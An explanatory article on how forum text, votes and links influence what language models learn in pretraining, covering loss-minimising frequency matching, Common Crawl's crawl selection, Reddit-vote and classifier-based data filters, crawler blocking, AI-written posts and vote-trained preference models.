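# How Social-Web Text and Engagement Signals Shape What Language Models Learn in Pretraining

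## What is a pretraining prior, and how does social-web text reach it?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a document, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers build such a model in stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, they train the model to make these predictions on a huge body of text, most of it from the public web. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Later stages, called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions.

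The social web is the part of the web where users write for one another, including forums, question-and-answer sites, comment sections and social media. These sites also record engagement signals, which are readers' reactions such as votes, likes, shares, replies and incoming links. Developers have used some of these signals to decide which text a model trains on. Forum users share expertise that exists nowhere else in writing, but they also repeat myths and post jokes, and other users vote for those too. How much of this ends up in a model's answers depends first on what pretraining rewards.

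### Next-token training

The training program gives the model the start of a passage from the corpus, and the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. The program then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. The cross-entropy loss is the average penalty over the corpus. After each batch of text, the program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the penalty on that text, and it repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

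Truth does not enter into the penalty anywhere. All that counts is which token came next in the document. Suppose that after a certain opening the corpus continues with answer A in a fraction *f* of cases and with answer B in the rest. A model that gives A the probability *q* pays, on average,

−*f* log *q* − (1 − *f*) log(1 − *q*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives *f*/*q* = (1 − *f*)/(1 − *q*), and the only solution is *q* = *f*. The model therefore minimizes its average loss by matching the frequency in the corpus. If it gives A a higher probability than that, the extra loss when B appears outweighs the reduction when A appears, and the reverse holds if the probability is too low.

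Now take a question with a popular wrong answer, and a corpus in which 100 documents answer it. The numbers are illustrative.

| Style of document | False answer | True answer | Probability of the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum (65 documents) | 55 | 10 | 55/65 ≈ 0.85 |
| Reference (35 documents) | 5 | 30 | 5/35 ≈ 0.14 |
| All (100 documents) | 60 | 40 | 60/100 = 0.60 |

If the text before the answer gives no hint of style, the loss is lowest, at 0.67 per document, when the model gives the false answer a probability of 0.60. A more accurate model that gave it a probability of only 0.05 would have a loss of 1.82, so training would push that model towards the false answer.

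Usually, though, the style of a text hints at its source. A chatty opening full of abbreviations tends to come from a forum, and a dry opening that includes a definition tends to come from a reference work. A model that uses this cue can assign the false answer a probability of 0.85 after the chatty opening and 0.14 after the dry one, which lowers its average loss from 0.67 to 0.42. Models learn to track what kind of document they are continuing because this reduction is large. The same model then completes the sentence wrongly after the chatty opening and correctly after the dry one.

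The pretraining prior is the probabilities a model assigns to possible continuations because of its pretraining text, before instructions or evidence in the prompt shift them. In the example, the prior on the claim is 0.60 with no cue, 0.85 after a forum-style opening and 0.14 after a reference-style one. So it makes little sense to ask for the prior on a claim without specifying the kind of text the model is continuing.

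A real model only approximates these frequencies, because it has limited capacity, the 100 documents word their answers in 100 different ways, and the model also generalises from text about other things. Minimising the loss moves the model's predictions towards the corpus frequencies, but experiments are needed to show how close a large model gets and what else affects its predictions.

### Four routes from a post to an answer

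The simplest way for social-web text to reach the prior is by being in the corpus. Each forum post there adds to the counts in the table, whether or not anyone voted for it.

Selection by engagement changes which posts enter the corpus. A developer might keep only posts above some number of votes, or only pages with many incoming links. The effect on the prior depends on what the cut correlates with. If the developer discards half of the forum documents at random, the overall probability of the false answer falls from 0.60 to about 0.48, because reference text now makes up more of the corpus. After a forum-style opening, the probability stays at 0.85. If the developer instead cuts by votes, and voters favor the false answer, that probability rises above 0.85.

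Votes can also serve as training labels in post-training. A developer takes two replies to the same post and trains the model, or a separate scoring model, to prefer the one with more votes. The vote is then the prediction target, which it never is in pretraining.

Retrieval involves no training. A search system finds posts when a user asks a question and puts them into the prompt. The best-known failure of this kind came from Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) dates their rollout to May 2024. That month, an Overview advised a user to mix glue into pizza sauce so that the cheese would stay on, and readers traced the tip to an old joke on Reddit. The error is much better evidence of what happens when a system retrieves a joke and summarises it as serious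 advice than of bad training data, which people still blame for it.

Votes affect the pretraining prior mainly by influencing which texts the corpus keeps, because the vote count itself usually doesn't reach the model. When building *Dolma*, an open English corpus of three trillion tokens, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) dropped Reddit comments with fewer than 3 votes and stored each remaining comment as a separate document. They treated a comment that barely met the threshold the same as one with thousands of votes. A crawled forum page may still contain a score as a stray number among the menus.

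Soldaini and colleagues trained small models of 1.2 billion parameters on three layouts of posts and comments: each one as a separate document, comments from a thread joined into a dialogue, and whole threads as single documents. Separate documents gave the best benchmark scores, and the team suspected that the artificial formatting of joined threads did some harm. But storing comments separately also means that when one user posts a myth and the next user corrects it, the model is trained on the two as unrelated texts.

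### How much of a corpus comes from the social web

The clearest figures come from Dolma, where Reddit supplies 89 billion of the 3,059 billion tokens (2.9%) and 377 million of the 4,367 million documents (8.6%). (Elsewhere the same paper puts Reddit at 80 billion tokens.) Reddit's share of tokens is smaller than its share of documents because its posts are short, even after the team removed comments under 500 characters. The social web as a whole makes up at least 2.9% of tokens, since another 2,479 billion come from general web pages, which include other forums that the table of sources does not list separately.

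Early corpora such as The Pile were assembled from named sources, so a reader could add up how much text came from forums. C4 and most of the large corpora since then come from a single source, the web archive Common Crawl. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) points out that recent ones such as FineWeb and DCLM have no summary of their contents, so someone has to classify the pages afterwards. Wettig and colleagues had a large model label sample pages by topic and by format, with 24 classes for each, then trained a small classifier to imitate those labels and applied it to 200 billion tokens. Question-and-answer forums have their own format class, but comment sections and discussion forums share one because the labelling model could not reliably tell them apart.

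Two counts put rough limits on the share. *DoTA-RAG* (2025), a paper on a retrieval system, reports the same classifier's results for a 15-million-document sample of FineWeb. The most common formats were news articles (17.4%), personal blogs (15.6%) and product pages (14.9%), so each of the two forum classes made up less than 14.9%. For *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA ran their own classifiers over more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots. News articles, blogs, and the websites of organisations and people made up over 65% of documents, and conversational text was sparse. Their classifier also rated most pages from online communities as low quality, so a developer who filters on such ratings will lose a larger share of forum text than of other text. In the English data for their experiments, sources they label conversational supplied 59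 billion of about 1,219 billion tokens, or 4.8%.

Dedicated dumps of social-web text, then, supply a few percent of the corpus, and the crawl contains an uncertain amount more. The influence of this text on the prior for a given question depends on its share of the documents that answer that question, rather than its share of the whole corpus. For many topics that share is probably small. But hardly any encyclopedia covers why a particular dishwasher beeps four times, so forum text may be nearly everything there is on that sort of question.

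Of two large open corpora from 2025, only one makes such counts easier. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from Essential AI, contains 24 trillion tokens of web text and labels each of its 23.6 billion documents by subject, page type, reasoning depth and technical correctness. Anyone can therefore count or exclude forum pages on a topic with a database query. The web pool behind *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, holds 8 trillion tokens divided into 480 buckets by 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. Its developers could also have divided the pool by format, but chose not to. They can adjust the amount of political text directly, but the amount of forum text depends on which pages their quality classifier scores highly within each topic.

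Soldaini and colleagues noted in 2024 that the makers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had disclosed almost nothing about their training data, not even its size. Baack (2024) writes in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* that leading companies cite competition as the reason. Many developers who release their models' weights are no more open about the data, and according to *Essential-Web v1.0*, developers are disclosing less over time. Any claim about what share of a leading commercial model's training data comes from forums is therefore an extrapolation from corpora like Dolma.

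### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl is a small Californian nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008. Its blog cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation report that found 64% of 47 language models had trained on some filtered version of the archive. For GPT-3, the archive supplied more than 80% of the training tokens. The pages Common Crawl fetches therefore limit what many models can learn from, and it chooses those pages by a kind of popularity.

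Its measure is harmonic centrality. As Common Crawl defines it, the score of a site *v* is

*H*(*v*) = Σ 1/*d*(*v*,*u*), summed over all other sites *u*,

where *d* is the distance between two sites in links. A site with three others one link away and four others two links away scores 3 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 5. PageRank, the older measure from Google, gives more weight to links from important sites, and spammers can inflate it by building farms of pages that link to one another. Harmonic centrality is harder to game in this way.

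When Allison (2024), in *URL seeds?*, asked on Common Crawl's mailing list how the crawl picks its starting points, Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl described a stratified sample. Each registered domain is a stratum, and its centrality rank determines how many of its pages go into the sample. Nagel had told Stegrell (2023), in *Mixture of questions*, that the addresses come from links on public pages and from sitemaps, the lists of pages that sites publish for crawlers. Baack, who interviewed the staff in 2023, reports that the database held 25 billion addresses that August and that a monthly crawl stopped at around three billion. New pages and pages that the crawler had not visited for a while got a bonus, but about half of each month's addresses had still been in earlier crawls, partly because the same top sites score high every time.

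An incoming link is an engagement signal, so engagement shapes the corpus before any developer filters it. The effect is crude because Common Crawl computes the score per domain and applies it to every page on that domain. A careful answer and a hoax on the same forum therefore benefit equally.

A high rank does not guarantee many pages, either. Common Crawl's statistics for its December 2025 crawl, CC-MAIN-2025-51, list the 500 domains with the most pages. The blog host Blogspot leads with 0.89% of pages, followed by Wikipedia with 0.20%. Reddit, Stack Overflow, Stack Exchange and Quora are not on the list, so each contributed fewer pages than the last entry, which has about 78,000 out of roughly 2.2 billion. Answers.com, an older question-and-answer site, is on the list with about 96,000. According to the statistics page, highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented because the crawler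 tries not to overload servers and obeys sites' restrictions on crawling.

### Licences, lawsuits and blocked crawlers

Site owners use a file called robots.txt to list which crawlers may not fetch which parts of a site. Compliance is voluntary, and Common Crawl complies. Baack reports that Facebook blocked Common Crawl long before the current disputes over AI, and that the New York Times and a growing number of other rights holders have since done the same.

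Reddit licensed its posts to Google in February 2024, a deal that Ibrahim and Zaki note because it falls within their study period. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, alleging that the company had scraped its posts without permission. The Reddit text in Dolma was collected when access was easier. It came from Pushshift, a third-party archive, and ends in March 2023. Developers with a licence can train on this year's posts, while those who rely on open data are limited to old dumps and whatever other sites have copied, so the Reddit text in open and closed corpora may be growing less alike.

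Misinformation news sites are far less likely than reputable ones to block AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examines the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable and 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, for rules against 63 AI crawlers. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation ones. Between 40 and 50% of reputable sites disallowed Common Crawl's crawler, while no single crawler was disallowed by as many as 5% of misinformation sites. Archived copies of the files show that the share of reputable sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to near 60% in May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites never reached 10%.

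Suppose blocking removes 45% of the reference-style documents among the 100 and none of the forum ones. The overall probability of the false answer then rises from 0.60 to 0.69, though it stays at 0.14 after a reference-style opening. Real corpora have some protection against this, because older crawls still contain past articles from sites that now block crawlers, publishers sell licences, and developers filter what they crawl. The gap has the same effect on a corpus whatever its cause, which may not be reliability itself. Reputable sites in the sample also tend to be more popular, and popular sites have staff to maintain a list of crawlers.

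### AI-written posts

Some of what looks like forum text now comes from language models. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) searched for such text in 51 large Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024, using a detector that scores how closely a text follows the word choices a language model would make. They tested only texts of at least 250 tokens, which left nine million comments, and counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector marked it so with 99% confidence. Machine text was marginal overall but reached 8.5% of comments in r/teenagers in February 2023 and 6.3% in r/askscience that July. In r/politics it never exceeded 1.3%. Because the settings were strict, these figures are more likely too low than too high, and they exclude short comments.

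The machine-written comments received about as many votes as human ones, and in a few cases more, so they would pass a vote threshold like Dolma's at about the same rate.

Medium and Quora seem to have more AI-generated text than Reddit. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) tracks Reddit to July 2024, and Quora and the blogging site Medium to October 2024. The share of text detected as AI-generated rose on all three after the release of GPT-3.5 and stayed lowest on Reddit. Before that release, the detector flagged about 1.3% of Reddit texts, below its false-alarm rate of 1.7%, so small percentages from such tools deserve little trust.

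Ibrahim and Zaki avoided the problem of false alarms by measuring only differences, since a constant error in the detector cancels out. They compared 26 Reddit communities where people ask for information (legal advice, tech support, medical questions) with 90 hobby communities, and in each group compared posts from before ChatGPT with posts from January 2024 to November 2025. The share of AI-written posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in the informational communities, but comments, where most of the answers are, showed no extra rise. The number of posts in those communities had not fallen noticeably after ChatGPT's launch, so people were still asking each other questions. A rise common to both kinds of community would cancel out too, so this comparison can't rule out a total share of AI text on Reddit well above 3%.

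## How are votes and links used to choose training text?

The oldest way to use engagement in pretraining is a vote threshold, where the developer keeps a text if enough people voted for it or for a link to it. Since 2020, developers have also used votes indirectly. They train a classifier on examples that voters approved of, then use it to pick similar pages from the whole crawl, including pages that nobody voted on.

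### WebText and its reconstructions

OpenAI built a corpus called WebText to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. Common Crawl was big enough but unreliable, and selecting pages by hand is expensive, so OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose pages. According to the documentation of OpenWebText2, a later reconstruction, OpenAI took the links from all Reddit submissions up to December 2017 with a score (upvotes minus downvotes, also called karma) of at least 3. It fetched the pages, removed duplicates, left out Wikipedia because it already had a copy, and cleaned the rest with rules it did not publish.

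In this procedure, users vote on the link, and they can upvote it for its headline without opening the page. WebText consists of the linked pages, so Reddit users chose the text, but mostly other people wrote it. For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues applied the same cutoff to Reddit comments, so users had voted directly on the text that entered the corpus.

OpenAI never released WebText. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen repeated the steps and published OpenWebText, which has 8.0 million documents and 40 GB of text. EleutherAI, an open research group, kept the threshold of 3 for OpenWebText2 but extended the period to April 2020, reaching 17.1 million documents and 65.9 GB. The group also planned a raw version with the Reddit data attached to each page, which would let other researchers try a different threshold.

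Most of the linked pages that pass the threshold come from a small share of sites. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, counted 311,000 domains in OpenWebText and found that 1% of them supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and the Guardian each supplied 1.5%, followed by the Washington Post, the New York Times and Reuters, so a cutoff of 3 votes selects mostly news prose when applied to links and forum prose when applied to comments. The voters were also unrepresentative of the public. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29.

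### GPT-3's classifier

WebText could only grow as fast as Reddit users posted links. OpenAI wanted far more text for GPT-3, so it trained a classifier to find Common Crawl pages that resembled text OpenAI already trusted. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, describes the classifier in an appendix. It was a logistic regression on the words in a document, trained with WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books as positive examples and unfiltered Common Crawl as negative examples. It gave every crawled page a score *s* between 0 and 1.

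OpenAI didn't simply keep the pages above some score. For each page, a program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution with parameter 9 and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 − *s*. The software function that OpenAI used draws numbers starting from 0, and the probability that a draw exceeds *x* is (1 + *x*)⁻⁹. Putting in *x* = 1 − *s* gives

probability of keeping the page = (2 − *s*)⁻⁹.

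| Score *s* | The draw must exceed | Probability of keeping the page |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1⁻⁹ ≈ 42% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.3⁻⁹ ≈ 9.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5⁻⁹ ≈ 2.6% |
| 0 | 1 | 2⁻⁹ ≈ 0.2% |

OpenAI wanted the random draw to let in a few pages that look nothing like WebText. The number depends on how common such pages are in the crawl. *AboutMe* (2024) found that classifiers of this type give most Common Crawl pages low scores. Suppose 95,000 of 100,000 pages score 0 and the other 5,000 score 0.9. The rule keeps about 186 of the pages that score 0 and 2,120 of those that score 0.9, so the low-scoring pages shrink from 95% of the pool to 8% of the corpus.

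EleutherAI reused the rule for *The Pile* (2021), with OpenWebText2 as the only source of positive examples. It set the Pareto parameter to 3, which kept 24% of pages, the amount it needed. A parameter of 9 would have kept 6%. These rates show that the draws start at 0, because every page would pass if they started at 1, as they do in the textbook version of the distribution.

Through this classifier, a few upvotes on a link in 2016 could affect how likely a page that no Reddit user had ever seen was to be chosen for training. But the classifier only learned which words are typical of upvoted links, encyclopedia articles and books, so it couldn't use anything else the voters had noticed about a page.

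### The DCLM classifier

DataComp-LM (DCLM) is a testbed for comparing training corpora. Participants start from the same 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text and train models with the same recipe, so differences in results come from the choice of data. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) used the testbed to compare filtering methods. A fastText classifier, a small, fast program that scores a document from its words and pairs of adjacent words, worked best.

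They trained it on 200,000 positive examples and 200,000 negative ones, which were random web pages. Half of the positives came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of mostly machine-written instructions and answers, and the rest from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit community where people ask for simple explanations. For each ELI5 question, they took the answer with the highest karma and broke ties in favour of the longest one. They used only questions with a score of at least 0, answers with a score of at least 5, and threads with at least three comments.

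The team then tried other sets of positive examples. Each time, they kept the top-scoring 10% of pages and trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens. CORE is the average score over 22 tasks, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25. The last row comes from a separate comparison with the same training settings.

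| Positive examples | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books (close to GPT-3's set) | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4 |

On CORE, selecting pages that resembled upvoted links gave a worse model than skipping the classifier altogether. The same goes for Wikipedia and for the mixture close to GPT-3's. Only the set with ELI5 and OpenHermes beat the unfiltered baseline. (Li and colleagues note that they could not properly measure how much scores vary from run to run, so the smaller gaps may be noise.)

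The comparison doesn't establish that Reddit's votes caused that win, because it has no set with ELI5 alone and none with poorly rated ELI5 answers. The team picked these sources to get question-and-answer text on many topics, and that format may explain the whole gain.

Selecting pages by links did not improve results. Li and colleagues divided web pages into fifths by the PageRank of their host and trained a smaller model on each fifth. The five models scored between 26.1 and 27.3 on CORE, with the highest-PageRank fifth scoring lowest, while a model trained on a sample from all five scored 27.8. Since every fifth scored below the mixture, narrowing the range of sites may itself lower scores, whichever fifth the developer keeps.

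### Do the newest pipelines still use votes?

Some developers use votes to choose training text through the DCLM classifier, whose training examples include top-karma answers. Li and colleagues used it to build DCLM-Baseline, a corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on this corpus reached 64% on MMLU, close to Llama 3 8B at 66%. Others adopted the method, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (September 2026) still describes the classifier, including its use of top-karma answers, as a way to score pages. *Olmo 3* reuses most of DCLM's rule-based cleaning, which involves no votes and removed 76% of the Olmo 3 pool. In this kind of pipeline, votes can affect selection only at the next stage, through the examples used to train the quality classifier.

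Two other recent filters don't need a record of what readers liked. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks pages by their similarity to benchmark questions, then trains a fastText classifier to imitate the ranking. *TBDFiltering* (2026) uses a language model to grade pages. With 172 billion training tokens, models trained on the pages it selected did significantly better on eight tasks than models trained on a random sample. However, a language model that grades pages has itself learned from text that earlier filters selected.

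### What these filters favour

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. School newspapers were useful because they come from all over the country and the team could match each one to census data by ZIP code.

Among 10,000 opinion pieces, the filter scored articles about Trump and the presidential election 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport 25 points higher. A text twice as long scored 9 points higher, and one that used "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower. Forum users often write in the first and second person, but the forum votes behind the filter had picked out news articles, which would explain the lower score for "I" and "you".

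Scores were also higher where the area around a school was wealthier, better educated and more urban. Each effect was small. For example, a 17-percentage-point rise in the share of adults with a degree was associated with a 1-point rise in the average score. Together, all the school and neighbourhood variables explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The team warns that the pattern may not carry over to social media.

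Most important for the pretraining prior, the filter didn't distinguish reliable from unreliable news. Gururangan and colleagues scored 9,900 articles from outlets rated high for factuality and 7,700 from outlets rated low, and found no significant difference between the two score distributions (*p* = 0.085). If the test covered all those articles, the distributions were nearly identical, with cumulative curves never more than about 2 percentage points apart. However, the ratings apply to whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet also prints many true articles.

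A result from Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, shows why this matters. They model a large, well-trained network whose probability for an answer equals the share of relevant training documents that give it. Let *p* be the share that gives the true answer before filtering. Let *r* be the fraction of false documents that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of true documents that it keeps. After filtering, the true answer has the probability

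*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*),

which is an improvement only if *r* is below 1. In the example of 100 documents from the first section, *p* is 0.40. A filter with *r* = 0.5 lowers the probability of the false answer from 0.60 to 0.43. With *r* = 1 it stays at 0.60, even if the filter throws away 98% of the corpus.

A filter that judges only style can get *r* below 1 by luck. If it keeps half of the reference documents and a tenth of the forum ones, 16 true and 8 false answers remain, and the false answer's share drops to 0.33. On a question where forum users are right and the polished pages are wrong, the same filter raises that share. The effect of a filter derived from votes therefore depends largely on whether votes track accuracy, which is a separate empirical question.

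### When filtering hurts

In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, EleutherAI's Leo Gao (2021) tested how a filter's strictness affects the models trained on the filtered text. He used GPT-3's sampling rule with a classifier that scored pages by their resemblance to those in OpenWebText2. At six settings of the Pareto parameter, the rule discarded between 41% and 93% of documents. Gao filtered enough of the crawl at each setting to get 40 GB of text, so stricter filtering didn't leave a model with less training data. He trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each corpus and tested it on 13 tasks.

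Results on some tasks stayed near chance or were too noisy to interpret. On most of the others, performance improved at first and then got worse as the filter became stricter, and a less filtered model beat the most heavily filtered one on almost every task. Gao estimated that GPT-3's filter discarded 98.7% of its data, which is stricter than any setting he tried.

Gao's explanation is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working once people optimize for it hard enough. Resemblance to upvoted links may correlate with quality across the web, but a very strict filter selects for the resemblance itself. Gao checked this by looking for text that is good but unlike WebText. The share of documents that resembled books held steady until the filter had discarded about 60% of the crawl, then fell sharply. Documents that resembled medical abstracts began to disappear earlier.

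Li and colleagues saw the opposite trend with their own classifier. Keeping the top 10% gave a CORE score of 41.0, compared with 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. The two results are compatible because the classifiers selected for different kinds of text. In the DCLM comparison, too, a strict filter aimed at OpenWebText2 did worse than no filter. How strict a filter should be depends on its positive examples.

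Whether filtering helps also depends on how much computing power the developer has. A filter helps when the developer has only enough to train on part of the crawl. Mohri and colleagues tested the case where the developer has enough to train on all of it many times over. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from unfiltered Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept 50% of the tokens, and the full DCLM-Baseline pipeline kept 2.1%. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version for more and more steps, and compared the lowest loss each could reach on three cleaner collections of web and synthetic text.

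For the smallest model, four of the five filters beat the raw sample and seemed likely to stay ahead however long training continued. From 330 million parameters upwards, the raw sample eventually beat all five. It went from being the worst choice at low budgets to the best at high budgets. The DCLM-Baseline version had only about 14 million tokens, which might have put it at an unfair disadvantage, so the team also tried a version with 100 million tokens, but the raw sample still did better.

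The researchers also added web documents with the words in random order to the training data, and the larger models ended up slightly better than without them. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" close together. Strings of random letters brought little benefit, but they did less harm as the models grew.

Raw text takes more passes to overtake filtered text when the sample is larger. In models with 1 billion parameters, it overtook the output of a standard filter after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten passes through 10 billion. Extrapolating to the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues put the crossover near 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They estimate that today's largest pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶, some 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. Filters will therefore be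 useful for years yet, though the crossover estimate extrapolates across many orders of magnitude from models of at most 7 billion parameters.

The experiments also measured how well models predict text, and a model can get better at that while learning more myths. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that a model will learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if its training text repeats this often enough, but they argue that such text is rare. In a search of Common Crawl for material on exam questions in four subjects, GPT-5-mini judged that supporting documents outnumbered refuting ones by at least twelve to one. But few people hold a popular wrong belief about facts from university biology, so the result is little evidence about questions where many people do.

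### Votes as training labels

In post-training, developers can use votes to train a separate scoring model, called a preference model or reward model. They use its scores to steer a language model towards highly rated answers. Question-and-answer sites supply many training pairs for the preference model because users vote on competing answers to the same question.

Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, built one at Microsoft from 905,000 Stack Exchange posts. For a pair in which answer A has more votes than answer B, their penalty is

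max(0, λ − [score(A) − score(B)]), with λ = log₁₀(votes for A / votes for B).

The size of the vote lead matters here, unlike with a vote threshold. If A has 100 votes and B has 10, λ is 1, and training pushes the two scores apart until they differ by 1. If A has 13 votes and B has 10, the scores only need to differ by 0.11.

Text alone predicts votes moderately well. *KARMA* (2026), a reward model built on Reddit scores, used only a comment's text and context and got 70.8% of cases right in a two-way test on new comments from many communities. In an earlier model that also used the time of posting and the user's history, those signals were highly influential, which suggests that part of a comment's score does not depend on its content.

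The Microsoft team tested their model on 500 difficult questions. Several language models had written the answers, and at least three people judged each pair of answers. A preference model trained on upvotes alone agreed with the majority 38.3% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. People preferred GPT-4's answers to ChatGPT's in 94% of pairs, but the upvote model agreed with them on only 28% of these comparisons.

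Noisy votes can't fully explain this, because noise would pull agreement towards 50%, not below it. Stack Exchange votes compare human answers with one another, so the model had never learned to judge the style of machine-written answers, and it gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people liked. It had also seen hardly any off-topic answers, since people rarely post them. When the team mixed in answers to related but different questions, the upvote model struggled to pick out the top-voted answer. Its mean reciprocal rank, which would be 100 if it always ranked that answer first, was 31 on Stack Exchange and 11 on ELI5. Adding such off-topic answers to the training data raised these figures to 64 and 55.

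That repair alone slightly lowered agreement on machine-written answers, to 34.2%. Agreement rose to 56.5% after the team added pairs of ChatGPT answers, one written with search results and one without. The full set of additions brought it to 66.8%, slightly above GPT-4's 65.4%.

One of those additions dealt directly with truth. Rosset and colleagues had a language model split a good answer into separate claims, change each claim into something false but believable, and join them into a fluent answer. They then trained the preference model to score the corrupted version lower than the original. Votes rarely provide such a pair, because two real answers to a question almost always differ in length, tone and timing as well as accuracy.

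## Do votes, likes and shares indicate accuracy?

A vote cutoff makes a corpus more accurate only if true posts pass it more often than false ones. But voters aren't usually judging truth. Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, asks its users to upvote answers they find useful, and Reddit users upvote jokes as well as explanations. Only people who see a post can vote on it, so its score also depends partly on when it was posted, where it appeared on the page and how the first few people voted.

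### What goes into a score

Reddit's ranking ties timing and position together. In 2014, according to Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, each community listed its posts by

log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) − (age in minutes)/750.

A post needed ten times the score to rank as high as one submitted twelve and a half hours later. Posts that got early votes rose up the page, where more people could see and vote for them, while the rest sank before most users had a chance to judge them.

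Stoddard measured how a story's starting position affected its final upvotes on Hacker News, a technology forum where users can upvote stories but not downvote them. The site shows 30 stories to a page, and a new story joins the main ranking once its score passes a minimum. He compared stories that joined with exactly 3 upvotes within 30 minutes of submission. These were practically tied, so whether one started on the first page or the second depended on which other stories were in the ranking at the time. Stories that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third. After controlling for the day and time of submission, starting on the first page added 57 upvotes on average. A developer with a cutoff of 10 upvotes would keep more than half of the stories that started on the first page, but less than half of those that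 started on the second or third.

This doesn't make scores meaningless. Stoddard also estimated how many votes each article would have received under fair conditions, with every article shown to the same number of people and all scores hidden. He called this the article's quality. To estimate it, he recorded votes every ten minutes for about two weeks and fitted the model

expected votes in ten minutes = exp(quality + position + *β*₁ × age + *β*₂ × log(score)).

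The model can separate the two effects because the same article appears at several positions over its life and many articles pass through the same position. He checked the method on data from MusicLab, an earlier experiment in which people downloaded songs by unknown artists from nine copies of one website. Eight copies ranked songs by downloads, and the ninth shuffled them and hid the download counts. The method used data from the first eight copies to predict the relative number of downloads in the ninth, and it did so well.

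On Hacker News, the rank correlation between articles' estimated quality and final score was 0.80, where 1 means identical rankings. In five large Reddit communities, it ranged from 0.54 in r/worldnews to 0.75 in r/todayilearned. Few mediocre articles reached the top, and few good articles that had attracted some attention ended up with low scores.

"Quality" here means appeal under equal exposure, so a hoax that everyone enjoys counts as a high-quality article. The correlations also leave out most of the posts near a low cutoff. Of about 5,000 stories submitted to Hacker News in the study period, only 1,500 reached the main ranking, and the median Reddit article in the data had 38 votes. Stoddard cites an estimate that more than half of all links on Reddit get at most one upvote. The study therefore offers little evidence about which posts rise from one vote to three, the range that matters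 for a cutoff like WebText's.

Reposting partly corrects for good links being overlooked. Stoddard looked at popular r/videos posts from 2012 whose videos had more than a million views on YouTube. Only 59% of these videos had become popular on their first submission, and the rest took two or more. A developer who collects links can keep one if any of its submissions does well. A comment is normally posted only once, so luck probably matters more in a corpus of comments than in a corpus of linked pages.

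### How people choose between answers

In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) used 23 million votes to study 250 communities on Stack Exchange, the question-and-answer network that includes Stack Overflow. For questions with at least two answers, they recorded each answer's position, length, author reputation and other features just before each vote. They then estimated how well each feature predicted which answer would get the vote.

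The two best predictors were position on the page and word share, which is an answer's length divided by the combined length of all the answers. The author's reputation, the number of links and the readability of the text made little difference.

The effect of position is hard to separate from that of quality, because Stack Exchange puts the highest-scoring answers at the top, so a good answer tends to be both high on the page and popular. Length can also be a sign of quality, but word count by itself had a slightly negative association with votes, so answers seem to have gained votes from taking up more of the page than the other answers. Position and word share also predicted votes better as the number of answers grew, as one would expect if people stop reading after the first few. Users were also more likely to vote for an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, even though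 acceptance doesn't change its text.

Burghardt and colleagues are cautious about the cause because their data are observational, and people who vote late, when there are many answers, may be less careful in general. They also had no independent measure of whether an answer was correct.

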